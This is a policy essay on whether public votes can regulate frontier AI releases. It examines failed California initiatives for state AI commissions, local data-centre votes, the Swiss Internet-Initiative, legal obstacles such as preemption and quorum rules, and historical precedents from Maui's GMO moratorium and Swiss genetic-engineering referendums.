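It is hard to tell how much the initiative contributed to this law. Many of the law's requirements had been in the merged text, and the threat of a public vote gave everyone a reason to negotiate. But the legislature had already passed a similar bill in 2025, before anyone filed an initiative, and might well have tried again without one. The threat was also much weaker by September, when the next available ballot was two years away.

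### The proposals for a state AI regulator

Newsom vetoed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the law he signed a year later mainly requires developers to publish information about their models' risks and safety incidents. Three initiatives filed on 1 December 2025 came much closer to giving California a say over whether a company could release a frontier model, which none of the child-safety measures would have done. Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat-chartering business, filed two of them, both of which would have created state commissions with power over AI companies. Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had been a whistleblower at OpenAI, filed the third.

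#### Oldham's AI Safety Commission

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a commission of seven experts, appointed by state officials and legislative leaders, to regulate large developers with substantial research operations in California. Those developers would have had to notify the commission before any "capability expansion", meaning an increase in a system's abilities, reach or autonomy that materially raised the risk of harm.

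The commission would have defined this more exactly, but the text listed criteria for the first months. For example, a company would have had to give notice before training or deploying a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or before reaching 5 million new Californian users within six months. Some criteria were out of date before signature gathering could begin. One was a 20% improvement on any of several tests, including MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Leading models already scored around 90% on it, so they could not improve by 20%.

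What happened after the notice depended on how the company compared with its competitors. The commission would have certified companies whose protections matched the best practices already in use in the industry. A certified company could go ahead 14 days after giving notice unless the commission issued an emergency order. An uncertified company had to wait 45 days, and the commission could delay it for up to 180 days more if all of the following were true:

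- The company's plan for preventing harm was materially inadequate.
- A certified company had shown that better protection was feasible.
- The shortcoming created a material risk of harm.
- The delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of certified competitors.

Under these rules, OpenAI could have released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 if it had been certified and had given notice in time. If the company had been uncertified and had given notice on 7 August, the day it announced its doubts about the model, it would have had to wait until 21 September, or longer if the commission ordered a delay.

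The commission could delay a company for weak protection in some area only if another company had shown better protection there, and the text expressly barred it from delaying the whole industry. So if every developer had equally weak defences against hackers, all of them could have kept releasing models. Another clause allowed the commission to require its approval for "high-risk" expansions, and courts might have had to decide how that fitted with the bar on industry-wide delays.

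Under the text, an emergency order required "substantial evidence" of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control or an attempt to get round required safety controls. The order would have lasted 14 days, and the commission could have extended it by up to 60 days after a hearing. CalMatters described a lower standard, reporting that the commission could slow or stop a model's development if members suspected a risk of catastrophe.

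Oldham's text treated publishing open weights as a capability expansion, so it required a company to have the risks assessed first. Once published, the model was beyond the commission's reach, which made the assessment the state's only chance to act. But a certified company would normally have had to give just 14 days' notice, the same as for a hosted model.

#### The two approval boards

Oldham's other initiative was stricter and applied to fewer companies. According to the official summary in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, AI developers that were nonprofits or public benefit corporations (companies committed to a public purpose as well as profit) would have needed a state commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities. Unlike the first measure, it would not clearly have let them proceed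 if the commission responded late or not at all.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026) describes fines that started at 5% of annual gross revenue and could rise to 100% for uncorrected violations. An executive could also have faced up to five years in prison for expanding a system without authorisation.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, but Google and Meta are not, so the measure could have restricted two of the leading developers without restricting their competitors. It might not have applied even to those two, because the official summary refers to companies incorporated "under California law" and both are incorporated in Delaware.

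Ramarao's (2026) proposed initiative, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act*, would have created a board to oversee nonprofit research organisations that had become for-profit or transferred substantial assets to a company. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, fits this description, but most other frontier developers do not. A regulated company working on advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before "materially expanding technological capabilities", according to the official summary reproduced in the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026).

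Under that wording, training a stronger model clearly expands a company's capabilities, but offering a finished model to more customers may not. The board might have closed this gap by regulation, if the courts let it. The Legislative Analyst's Office wrote in *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) that it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow all of the measure's provisions.

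Under all three proposals, voters would have voted once, to create a body of appointed experts. Its members would then have judged the evidence about each model and decided how much risk was acceptable. Voters who supported such a body therefore could not be sure whether it would block a particular release.

#### Why the proposals failed

Oldham never built a campaign. SFist reported that he told Politico he wrote the proposals himself, with chatbots helping on legal points, and only wanted to raise awareness. The state cleared both proposals for signature gathering in early February 2026. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, he withdrew them on 26 February and blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

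OpenAI suspected that a competitor or an opponent was behind him. It found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and that his mother was a friend of, and past investor in, Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign-finance watchdog, to look into his connections. OpenAI also questioned whether he was linked to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the anonymous group behind Ramarao's measure.

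Oldham said that he had never heard of the coalition, that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, and that her job was a coincidence. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them. It also objected to what it called an apparent "personal attack on one of our employees".

The evidence doesn't support either side's strongest claim. A family connection does not show that Anthropic wrote or paid for anything, and a company that secretly sponsored the public-benefit measure would have invited regulation of itself. SFist's account of Oldham's interview describes OpenAI's research into his background and its complaint, but no explicit threat. Even if OpenAI was entitled to complain, a complaint from a company of its size could easily frighten someone with no lawyers or campaign funds.

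Ramarao had lawyers but needed money. Her campaign published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other wealthy people for financial support, according to Ballotpedia. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that compete with OpenAI, so their help would have raised the same suspicions that Oldham faced. Her deadline for submitting signatures was 3 August, but a measure had to qualify by 25 June to appear on the November ballot. Her measure does not seem to have qualified by then.

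### Data-centre votes in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions decided questions about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Voters opposed or restricted the projects in all but one of the communities NPR described. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*, which carries NPR's report, lists 21 measures in Ohio alone. Nationwide, at least 12 places limited the size of data centres and six others banned new ones. These results date from the day after the election, before officials had certified the counts.

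The questions differed in scope. In Trenton, Ohio, voters banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, which rules out the large sites that frontier developers need but allows smaller ones. Hubbard, also in Ohio, banned new data centres of any size and barred owners from converting existing buildings into them. In Harwood, North Dakota, 75% of voters rejected restrictions on industrial projects in general, including data centres. NPR called Harwood the only community that had supported data centres.

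The Cato Institute cautions against treating this as a national verdict on AI, because 21 of the restrictions were in Ohio and they ranged from bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. (Cato says all 21 Ohio measures passed, while NPR gives 21 as the number on the ballot.) Cato wants light regulation of AI, so it has a reason to play down the results. But it supports letting communities make these decisions, even when they reject a data centre.

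Cato's broader evidence about voters is mixed. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Yet 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in that vote, and 58% thought AI would hurt society. The 1% and 55% figures are compatible, since voters can care about an issue without ranking it first. Both figures combine AI with data centres, so they don't show which one voters had in mind.

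Much of the opposition to data centres comes from local concerns unrelated to AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 77% of Americans were concerned that data centres would raise electricity prices. People may vote against a data centre next door even if they use ChatGPT every day, or for one that brings in tax revenue even if they fear superintelligence. The bans also apply to data centres regardless of what their computers do. Hubbard's ban covers a data centre that hosts ordinary websites, but it doesn't stop residents from using a new model that runs in another state.

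Local votes on data centres were decisions about land use, so they are poor evidence of how the same people would vote on releasing a model. But if enough places refused data centres, companies would have to build in more expensive locations and might train fewer large models. Senator Bernie Sanders has already cited the local rejections in calling for a national ban, according to Cato.

### The Swiss Internet-Initiative

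Switzerland may hold a national vote on duties for AI companies. The "Internet-Initiative", launched by a foundation set up by the entrepreneur Guido Fluri, would require online platforms, search engines and AI providers to analyse the risks of their services and act to limit them. Companies that failed to do so would face consequences, according to Swissinfo's *Breite Allianz lanciert Volksinitiative für mehr Schutz im Netz*. The campaign focuses mainly on illegal content, such as child abuse, fraud and disinformation. Politicians from six parties support it, from the right-wing Swiss People's Party to the Greens.

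Swiss law gives the campaigners 18 months, until 3 September 2027, to collect 100,000 signatures. They need about 180 a day, far fewer than a Californian campaign needs, which makes it easier for volunteers to collect them. But a Swiss federal initiative has to amend the constitution, and parliament normally writes the detailed rules after a yes vote.

Nothing in Swissinfo's account suggests that a company would need permission before releasing a model. A chatbot provider might have to check whether criminals could use its service for fraud and add safeguards, but it could still choose its own launch date. The initiative's practical effect would depend on which safeguards parliament considered sufficient and what penalties it set.

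## What a vote can bind, and how long it takes

If voters approve a rule that no company may offer a frontier model to the public until an independent body has assessed it, opponents could challenge the rule in court. Most of their likely arguments would not concern whether the model is dangerous. They could argue that the voters had no power to make such a rule, that a higher law displaces it (preemption), or that it restricts trade or speech too much. Some countries also disregard a result if too few people voted, and a legislature may be able to rewrite the rule later.

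| Test | California | A county in California | Switzerland | An EU member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Broad power over health and safety | Only what the state leaves to it | Voters can amend the federal constitution | Varies; Italian voters can only repeal existing laws |
| Preemption | Federal law | Federal and state law | Mandatory international law | EU law, including the AI Act |
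| Trade and speech | US Constitution | US and state constitutions | The amendment becomes part of the constitution | EU free-movement rules; national and European rights |
| Turnout quorum | None | None | None, but most cantons must also agree | Varies; over half of eligible voters in Italy |
| Later changes | Need a new public vote unless the measure allows otherwise | Same as for the state | Parliament writes the detailed law | Varies |

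### The Maui County vote

On 4 November 2014, voters in Maui County, Hawaii, narrowly approved a moratorium on growing and testing genetically modified crops. Monsanto and other companies grew seed there for farmers around the world. The mayor and the county council had opposed the measure. Thirteen days after the vote, the county agreed to a court order blocking the moratorium, which never took effect.

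Federal judge Susan Mollway struck the measure down in June 2015. She stressed that she was not ruling on whether GMO crops were good or bad, according to Civil Beat's *Federal Judge Strikes Down Maui County's GMO Farming Moratorium* (2015). In *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the result but treated experimental and commercial crops differently.

Federal law was enough to override local restrictions on experimental crops. The Plant Protection Act bars states and counties from restricting the interstate movement of a plant pest that the US Department of Agriculture already regulates. The department treated nearly all new GMO plants as pests until it had cleared them, because developers had used a bacterium on its pest list to make them. The Act also counts releasing a plant into the environment as movement, so it covered open-air test fields. The campaigners replied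 that they were worried about pesticides and the contamination of neighbouring crops, which the pest rules did not address. The judges considered this irrelevant because otherwise any county could avoid the Act by stating a different purpose.

Once the federal agriculture department clears a crop, it has no further power over it, and the court found that Congress had left regulation of those commercial crops to the states and counties. But Hawaii already had a comprehensive system for controlling harmful plants, and the judges inferred that the state legislature wanted no local additions to it. Although no state law or regulation mentioned GMO crops specifically, the state's agriculture department could have restricted them, and the court considered that enough.

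On the same day, the Ninth Circuit (2016) also ruled against Hawaii County's restrictions on GMO crops and Kauai's rules on pesticides and GMO crops. County councils had passed both, and the court's reasoning was much the same as in Maui's case, so the public vote gave Maui's measure no extra protection. The Daily Astorian's *State and local GMO bans declared legal* (2016) explained that elsewhere in the American West, local bans on cleared crops remained possible where state law allowed them.

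A California county that voted to block an AI release would probably lose in court faster than Maui did. The frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025 expressly overrides new local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk. The state is in a stronger position because there is no federal law on AI models comparable to the Plant Protection Act.

Officials may also decline to defend a measure, as in the Maui case, where the county took no position on appeal and left the campaigners to argue for it. Sponsoring an initiative does not entitle anyone to defend it in federal court, so the campaigners had to show that GMO farming harmed them personally. Two of them were farmers who feared losing customers if modified pollen reached their crops. Someone worried about an unreleased AI model would find it much harder to prove a concrete and imminent injury.

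### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) put the total at stake nationwide at about $21 billion. The order also directed agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws. A governor could therefore come under pressure to suspend a rule that voters had approved, although a state court might not allow it.

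The order's exception for child safety covers only the bill that the White House was to propose to Congress, which could not displace otherwise lawful state child-safety laws. Klaus and colleagues suggested that the exception might spare California's chatbot initiatives, but it does not extend to the section on the task force, so the Justice Department could still have sued over a child-safety initiative. The proposed bill also had to leave most state rules on data centres in place, but the order did not protect state rules on releasing models. In March 2026 the White House went further and recommended that states not regulate AI development at all, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

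An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. In the Maui case, the judges gave almost no weight to a 1984 White House statement in favour of national consistency, because it lacked the force of law. The same reasoning would apply to the 2025 order. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement claiming that existing federal law displaces some state AI laws, but the legal force of that statement is also doubtful.

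By late November 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado, the only state whose AI law Trump's order criticised by name, had replaced that law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had postponed its law before Trump signed the order. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the Justice Department has since put the work of its AI task force under a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November.

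A federal statute would threaten a state vote much more than the order does. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill's original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A required assessment before release might have counted as an audit. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants it to displace only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

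Even some defenders of state power would leave the largest risks to the federal government. The country's governors proposed that division in November (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, has proposed it too (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under such a division, a state could regulate a chatbot for children but might have no say over a model that can attack power stations.

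### Trade and speech

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses or burden that trade too heavily. In 2018 Californians approved an initiative, Proposition 12, that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, but the Supreme Court let the ban stand, five to four, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Cato Institute argues that one state's AI safety rules could in practice govern the whole country, but the ruling makes that a weaker legal objection.

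A rule about offering a model to Californians would resemble Proposition 12 if it treated local and outside developers alike, but a rule that stopped a Californian company from releasing a model anywhere in the world would be easier to challenge.

The free-speech risk is harder to judge. In 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that turn real people's pictures into sexual images, with only one legislator voting against the ban. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, calling it a ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression". The Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

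Minnesota's ban on AI nudification had near-unanimous support, but it did not stay in force. On 4 September a district judge refused to suspend it, partly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. Four weeks later an appeals court temporarily blocked it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

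A release rule would apply whatever the model wrote or drew, and American courts are usually more lenient with rules that don't target particular content. The law is less clear for open weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as programmers read code, so courts might or might not extend that protection to them.

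### Switzerland and the European Union

The Swiss parliament can invalidate an initiative before the vote only on narrow grounds, such as a breach of mandatory international law. It has more influence after the vote, when it turns the new constitutional article into detailed rules. In 2014 Swiss voters approved immigration quotas, but the law parliament passed in 2016 left them out because they would have broken an agreement with the EU. Parliament could weaken a vote on AI in the same way.

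A national vote can bind less in an EU country, because the AI Act is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act permits them. National courts must set aside a law that conflicts with EU law, even if voters approved it in a referendum. The EU can choose to allow national exceptions, and since 2015 it has let governments ban the growing of GMO crops that it has approved. The AI Act has no similar opt-out for frontier models, although a government might try to justify a narrow restriction on national-security grounds.

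### Italy's 2005 referendum

In 2004 Italy banned research on human embryos and the use of donated eggs or sperm in fertility treatment. It also limited doctors to creating three embryos at a time. Opponents collected enough signatures for a referendum, held on 12 and 13 June 2005, on repealing parts of the law. Under the Italian constitution, the result of a referendum to repeal a law counts only if more than half of eligible voters take part. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, who led the Catholic bishops' conference and supported the law, urged people to stay at home.

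Only about 26% voted in Italy's referendum. Between 77% and 89% of them chose repeal on each of the four questions, but the law stayed as it was. The Constitutional Court later struck down two of the provisions that the referendum had failed to repeal, the three-embryo limit and the ban on donors.

With this kind of quorum, staying at home can be more effective than voting no. Suppose that out of 100 eligible voters, 40 want repeal and 25 oppose it. If all 65 vote, turnout is 65% and repeal wins 40 to 25. If the 25 opponents stay at home, turnout is 40% and the law survives.

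Ruini's appeal does not explain all of the low turnout, because turnout was about as low in an unrelated Italian referendum in 2003. He had an easier task than his opponents because people who didn't vote because they were uninterested or away also helped his side. Supporters of an AI restriction would face the same disadvantage in any country with a turnout quorum. If the rule instead required yes votes from, say, 25% of the electorate, opponents would have no reason to abstain.

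### When legislatures change the result

American states differ widely in how well they protect initiatives from their legislatures. South Dakotans approved an anti-corruption law in November 2016, and their legislature repealed it less than three months later. California's legislature needs the voters' permission to amend or repeal an initiative, which can come from a new vote or from a clause in the original measure.

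Strong protection also makes a measure hard to update, which was Senator Padilla's objection to California's child-safety initiative. Maui's measure would have been even harder to change. Any change would have required an environmental and health study, a public hearing, a two-thirds vote of the council, and a finding by the council that the change would bring significant benefits and no significant harm.

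### Eight leading models in one ballot cycle

Common Sense Media filed its child-safety initiative on 22 October 2025 for the election of 3 November 2026, about 54 weeks later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index. In 2026 it found that the median time a model held first place on the index between February 2024 and June 2026 was about seven weeks. The time between the filing and the election is nearly eight times as long.

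| Interval | Length | Seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's filing to the November 2026 election | 54 weeks | 7.7 |
| Maui's vote to the appeal ruling | 106 weeks | 15.2 |
| OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra to California's November 2028 election | 118 weeks | 16.8 |

These counts are rough because a median ignores how long the longest leads lasted. People also keep using a model after a better one appears, so a late vote can still matter. However, evidence of an old model's dangers is of little use for judging the newest ones. Litigation can add as much delay as the ballot process. If a court blocked a measure two weeks after the election, as in Maui, and the appeal took as long as it did there, about three years would pass between the filing and a final ruling.

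### Three designs for an AI ballot measure

A vote on one model gives voters something definite to judge, including that model's test results. But the vote would probably come too late, because a proposed initiative has no legal force and the developer can release the model during the campaign. If the measure passed, the company could offer a slightly retrained successor under another name. California's constitution also bars ballot measures that give a named private corporation "any power or duty", which could rule out a question about an OpenAI model.

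A standing rule avoids most of these problems because it applies to every model that meets a measured threshold. Choosing the threshold is hard. The number of training operations is fairly easy to calculate before training starts, but better methods can later produce the same abilities with less computing. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly, but its result depends on who runs it and how hard they try, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it. Letting a regulator update the threshold would help, but it would also move part of the decision from voters to officials.

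A moratorium that expires unless renewed is easier to correct, because a bad rule eventually lapses. Maui's "temporary moratorium" had no end date, so the appeals court called it a ban. But developers can keep training during a moratorium and release a much stronger model the day it ends. The length is also hard to choose. Fiefia objected to a three-year limit on state laws in a proposed federal bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the same objection could apply to a three-year moratorium.

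Who controls renewal matters even more. If the legislature has to act to extend a moratorium, opponents only have to stall until it expires. The Swiss parliament, however, has several times extended the five-year moratorium on GMO crops that voters approved in 2005.

Open weights weaken all three designs. A developer that expects to lose a vote on one model can publish the weights before election day. Under a standing rule, it could publish a model just below the threshold, and users could then train it past that threshold. If a moratorium lapsed for a week before lawmakers renewed it, a developer could use that week to publish a model permanently.

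A state can restrict a foreign developer's model more easily if the developer hosts it than if it publishes the weights. The state can threaten to fine a company that has offices or paying customers in the state, and some companies will block local users to avoid a dispute. A laboratory in China with no assets in California could ignore the fine, and if it had published its weights, Californians could download them from a server in another country. The state would then have to regulate how local businesses, hospitals and public agencies used the model.

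## Swiss votes on genetic engineering

Swiss voters voted several times on genetic engineering and embryo research between 1998 and 2016. In 1998 they rejected a ban on genetically modified animals and crops, but in 2005 they banned farmers from using GMOs for five years, and parliament has kept that moratorium in place since. They also approved research on embryonic stem cells and the genetic testing of embryos. Another initiative on genetically modified food is now on its way to a vote.

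### How a Swiss initiative passes

A Swiss popular initiative amends the federal constitution, so it needs a double majority, meaning a majority of voters nationwide and majorities in most of the 26 cantons, the country's states. Six cantons have half a vote each and the rest have one, so an initiative needs at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. In 2020 an initiative on the conduct of Swiss companies abroad won 50.7% of the popular vote but failed because too few cantons approved it. The Internet-Initiative, which includes duties for AI companies, would also need a double majority.

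Constitutional amendments that parliament proposes always go to a vote and need the same double majority. An ordinary law goes to a vote only if its opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and then a simple majority of voters decides.

### What the 1998 initiative would have banned

Critics of genetic engineering launched the Gene Protection Initiative in April 1992 with the support of 23 environmental, animal-welfare, farming and development organisations, according to Benteli (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. They handed in 111,063 valid signatures the following year, but the vote did not take place until 7 June 1998. The initiative contained three bans:

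- Nobody could make, acquire or pass on genetically modified animals.
- Nobody could release GMOs into the environment.
- Nobody could patent modified animals or plants, their parts, the methods used on them or the resulting products.

It also called for a law requiring applicants to prove that their work was useful and safe and had no alternative, and to explain why it was ethically acceptable. Researchers objected that nobody can prove in advance that basic research will be useful. In *The People versus the Life Industry*, the campaigners Baumann and Pimbert (1998) replied that this duty would apply only to research that might endanger health or the environment, and that about 90% of genetic engineering research fell outside that category.

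The initiative's ban on modified animals had no exception for medicine. In *La participación ciudadana en la regulación del progreso médico*, Braun cites a count of about 400 projects at Swiss universities, with 2,000 scientists, that used modified mice. Braun was president of Gen Suisse, a foundation that opposed the initiative, and he says that his interpretation of the events is partial. But the text of the initiative supports his point that the ban would have applied to these mice.

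Under the initiative, drugs made by modified bacteria in closed tanks would have stayed legal, as its sponsors stressed in the booklet that every voter received. The Bundesrat (1998), Switzerland's seven-member government, pointed out in the same booklet that the initiative could not stop shops from importing and selling modified food. A yes vote would therefore not have kept modified soya off the shelves.

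The government wanted voters to reject the initiative and offered no alternative on the ballot. Parliament also opposed it, but asked the government for a package of stricter laws, called Gen-Lex, on permits, liability, labelling and an ethics commission. A voter who wanted firmer rules without bans could therefore vote no and hope that Gen-Lex would pass. The initiative's sponsors complained that Gen-Lex was vague and non-binding and left out patents.

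The politicians largely kept their word. Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act in 2003. Baumann and Pimbert had objected that the early plans made farmers liable for damage instead of the companies that sold them the seed. The finished act made the company holding the permit liable for damage to farms. Although the campaigners lost the vote, it probably led to a stricter law.

### The scientists' campaign

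Scientists published a full-page newspaper letter with 428 signatures, but the public responded poorly to their early appeals to logic, according to Bilim ve Teknik (1999), a Turkish science magazine. The Independent's *Under the microscope* recounted that the drug companies then paid for posters of sick children beside the researchers trying to cure them. A Nobel laureate also began writing for a popular tabloid.

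Braun singles out three events that got a lot of television coverage in 1998. All the Swiss Nobel laureates, including those who did not work in biology, held a press conference. Three government ministers explained in a joint interview why they opposed the initiative, although two of them belonged to the Social Democratic Party, which supported it. Then about 2,000 researchers marched in Zurich and a similar number in Geneva. Braun says industry was not behind any of them.

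Industry campaigned against the initiative. Fritz Gerber, the chairman of the drug company Roche, warned that a ban would leave Swiss biomedical research "totally crippled" (Financial Times, *Swiss vote could "cripple" biomedical research*, 1998). Baumann and Pimbert put the cost of industry's campaign at 35 million Swiss francs. That figure comes from industry's opponents and may be too high, but Menzi's *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (2010) confirms that it was the most expensive Swiss referendum campaign up to then. Some professors also campaigned against the initiative, and their opponents filed an official complaint about them.

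The initiative's supporters had their own experts, including a committee of doctors and the Basel ecologist Florianne Koechlin. They cited Danish experiments in which a gene for herbicide resistance spread from modified oilseed rape to a wild relative within one generation. They also warned of new allergies. Braun says scientists used an email network to answer such claims immediately, and that the campaigners dropped the allergy argument after researchers challenged it. He adds that the campaigners moved towards ethical objections he considers vague, such as the dignity of animals. But those objections were in the initiative from the start, and scientists could not have answered them with laboratory results.

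The initiative would have made many university scientists' experiments illegal. They were experts on what the ban would do to research, and they also had a great deal to lose from it. This is a simpler explanation for their unity than the one Baumann and Pimbert gave, though theirs may be partly true. Baumann and Pimbert found the unity suspicious and suggested that many of the scientists depended on industry money and that anyone who admitted to risks might get a call from a company.

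### Why the ban lost

According to Baumann and Pimbert, 57% of the Swiss would have voted yes in November 1997. Shortly before the vote, Times Higher Education's *Swiss take genes to the polls* (1998) reported that the two sides were about level. Every canton and 66.7% of voters rejected the initiative, on a turnout of about 41%.

The change in opinion was large, but some accounts exaggerate it. The Independent reported that over 60% had favoured the ban a year earlier. That number probably comes from a different question, since in the polls Braun cites, 62% opposed genetic engineering in general at the start of the campaign and only 22% wanted a general ban. By the end, these figures had fallen to 33% and 12%. Support for Swiss initiatives also usually falls as a vote approaches, whether or not Nobel laureates are involved.

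*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998* (Hardmeier and Scheiwiller, 1998) provides the best evidence on voters' reasons, based on interviews with about 1,000 eligible voters after the vote. It found that 77% agreed that genetic engineering makes new treatments for AIDS, cancer and other diseases possible, up from 57% in 1992. Of those who agreed, 78% voted no, while hardly any of the very few who disagreed did.

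Of those who voted, 57% opposed genetic engineering in animals, but 48% of these opponents still voted against the proposed ban. This group made up more than a quarter of all voters. If they had voted in line with their opinion, about 60% of voters would have approved the ban.

Opponents renamed the initiative the "Gene Ban Initiative", and the name came into common use. When asked what the initiative was about, 56% of respondents mentioned bans or restrictions and only 7% mentioned protection. The name was loaded but fair, because the text contained three bans.

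Medicine was one of several reasons for the result. When people who voted no explained their decision in their own words, 30% mentioned research, 28% said they opposed bans on principle, 23% mentioned medical uses and 22% mentioned the economy (they could give more than one reason). Few mentioned farming or food. About two-thirds of all respondents agreed that a lack of Swiss research would send more chemical-industry jobs abroad.

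The effect of the campaign itself is harder to measure. In 1997, 26% of respondents said media coverage had turned them against genetic engineering, and 12% said it had made them more favourable. In 1998, 10% said it had turned them against it, 16% said it had made them more favourable, and 64% said it had not influenced them at all. People are poor judges of what influences them, so these answers are weak evidence either way.

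Koechlin blamed the defeat on the dominance of medical issues. She told BioWorld that she was "still convinced" most Swiss people did not want modified food or genetic engineering in agriculture, and that her group might launch an initiative on that alone.

### The farming moratorium of 2005

Supporters of a moratorium on modified crops first tried to get it into the Gene Technology Act. When parliament refused, they submitted an initiative in September 2003, according to the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering. The new text was far narrower than the one from 1998. It proposed a five-year ban on importing or selling modified seeds and plants for farming, gardening or forestry, and modified animals for producing food. The ban did not cover medicine or laboratory research, and companies could still import modified food and animal feed under the existing rules.

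The government and parliament opposed this initiative too. Opponents argued that labels already let shoppers avoid modified food, and that nobody would invest in research if farmers were forbidden to use the results. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters and all 26 cantons approved the initiative, only the 15th to pass since 1891. Even Basel, home to Novartis, Roche and the seed company Syngenta, voted yes with 50.8%, according to GMWatch's *Background on "spectacular victory" in Switzerland* (2005).

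Farmers' support was probably the biggest difference from 1998. The Swiss Farmers' Union had opposed the first initiative, but it launched the moratorium initiative together with environmental and consumer groups and the Greens. Hirter (2005) explains that politicians with ties to farming persuaded seven cantonal branches of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, and seven of the Christian Democrats, to defy their national parties. Conservative voters could therefore support the moratorium without aligning themselves with environmental groups such as Greenpeace.

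Farmers also had a commercial reason. The sponsors argued in the Bundesrat's voter booklet that GMO-free farming would help Swiss food stand out at home and abroad. Swiss farmers have high costs and can rarely compete on price, so they had more to gain from a reputation for natural food than from a slightly cheaper maize crop.

The moratorium also required voters to give up very little. Farmers were not growing modified crops commercially, and even opponents said the ban would change little in practice, as news reports collected in GMWatch's *Switzerland backs GM crop ban* (2005) show. Unsure voters could keep things as they were by voting no in 1998, and a yes vote in 2005 also kept farming as it was. Those who feared the ban might be a mistake knew it would expire.

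In an October 2005 poll reported in GMWatch's *Swiss likely to approve GM moratorium* (2005), 47% supported the moratorium, 36% opposed it and 17% were undecided, so the yes side gained support late in the campaign. In Hardmeier and Scheiwiller's survey after the 1998 vote, 60% of women and 46% of men said they would not eat modified food. The later overview *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries* attributes the 2005 result to a widespread view that GMOs were risky, morally dubious and of no obvious benefit. Any of these objections could be enough to lead someone to vote yes, but only the first depends mainly on scientific evidence about safety.

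### What the research found, and what parliament did

The government used the pause to study the risks. Shortly after the vote, it commissioned National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59) from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research. The programme had 12 million francs for about 30 projects, and its researchers also reviewed more than 1,000 studies from abroad.

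Scientists grew wheat outdoors near Zurich and Lausanne that had been given an extra gene against mildew, a fungal disease. In a greenhouse, without fungicide, the modified plants produced about twice as much grain as unmodified ones. Outdoors, some modified lines produced up to 56% less than unmodified plants, and two had far more ergot, a poisonous fungus. Simon Zeller and colleagues published these results in 2010, showing that a greenhouse test alone would have been misleading. A total ban on releases, like the one voters rejected in 1998, would have made the outdoor test illegal.

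The trials were also expensive to protect. In 2008 masked activists broke into the site near Zurich and destroyed part of the crop. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated in 2011 that for every euro spent on research at the Swiss field trials, another 78 cents went on security.

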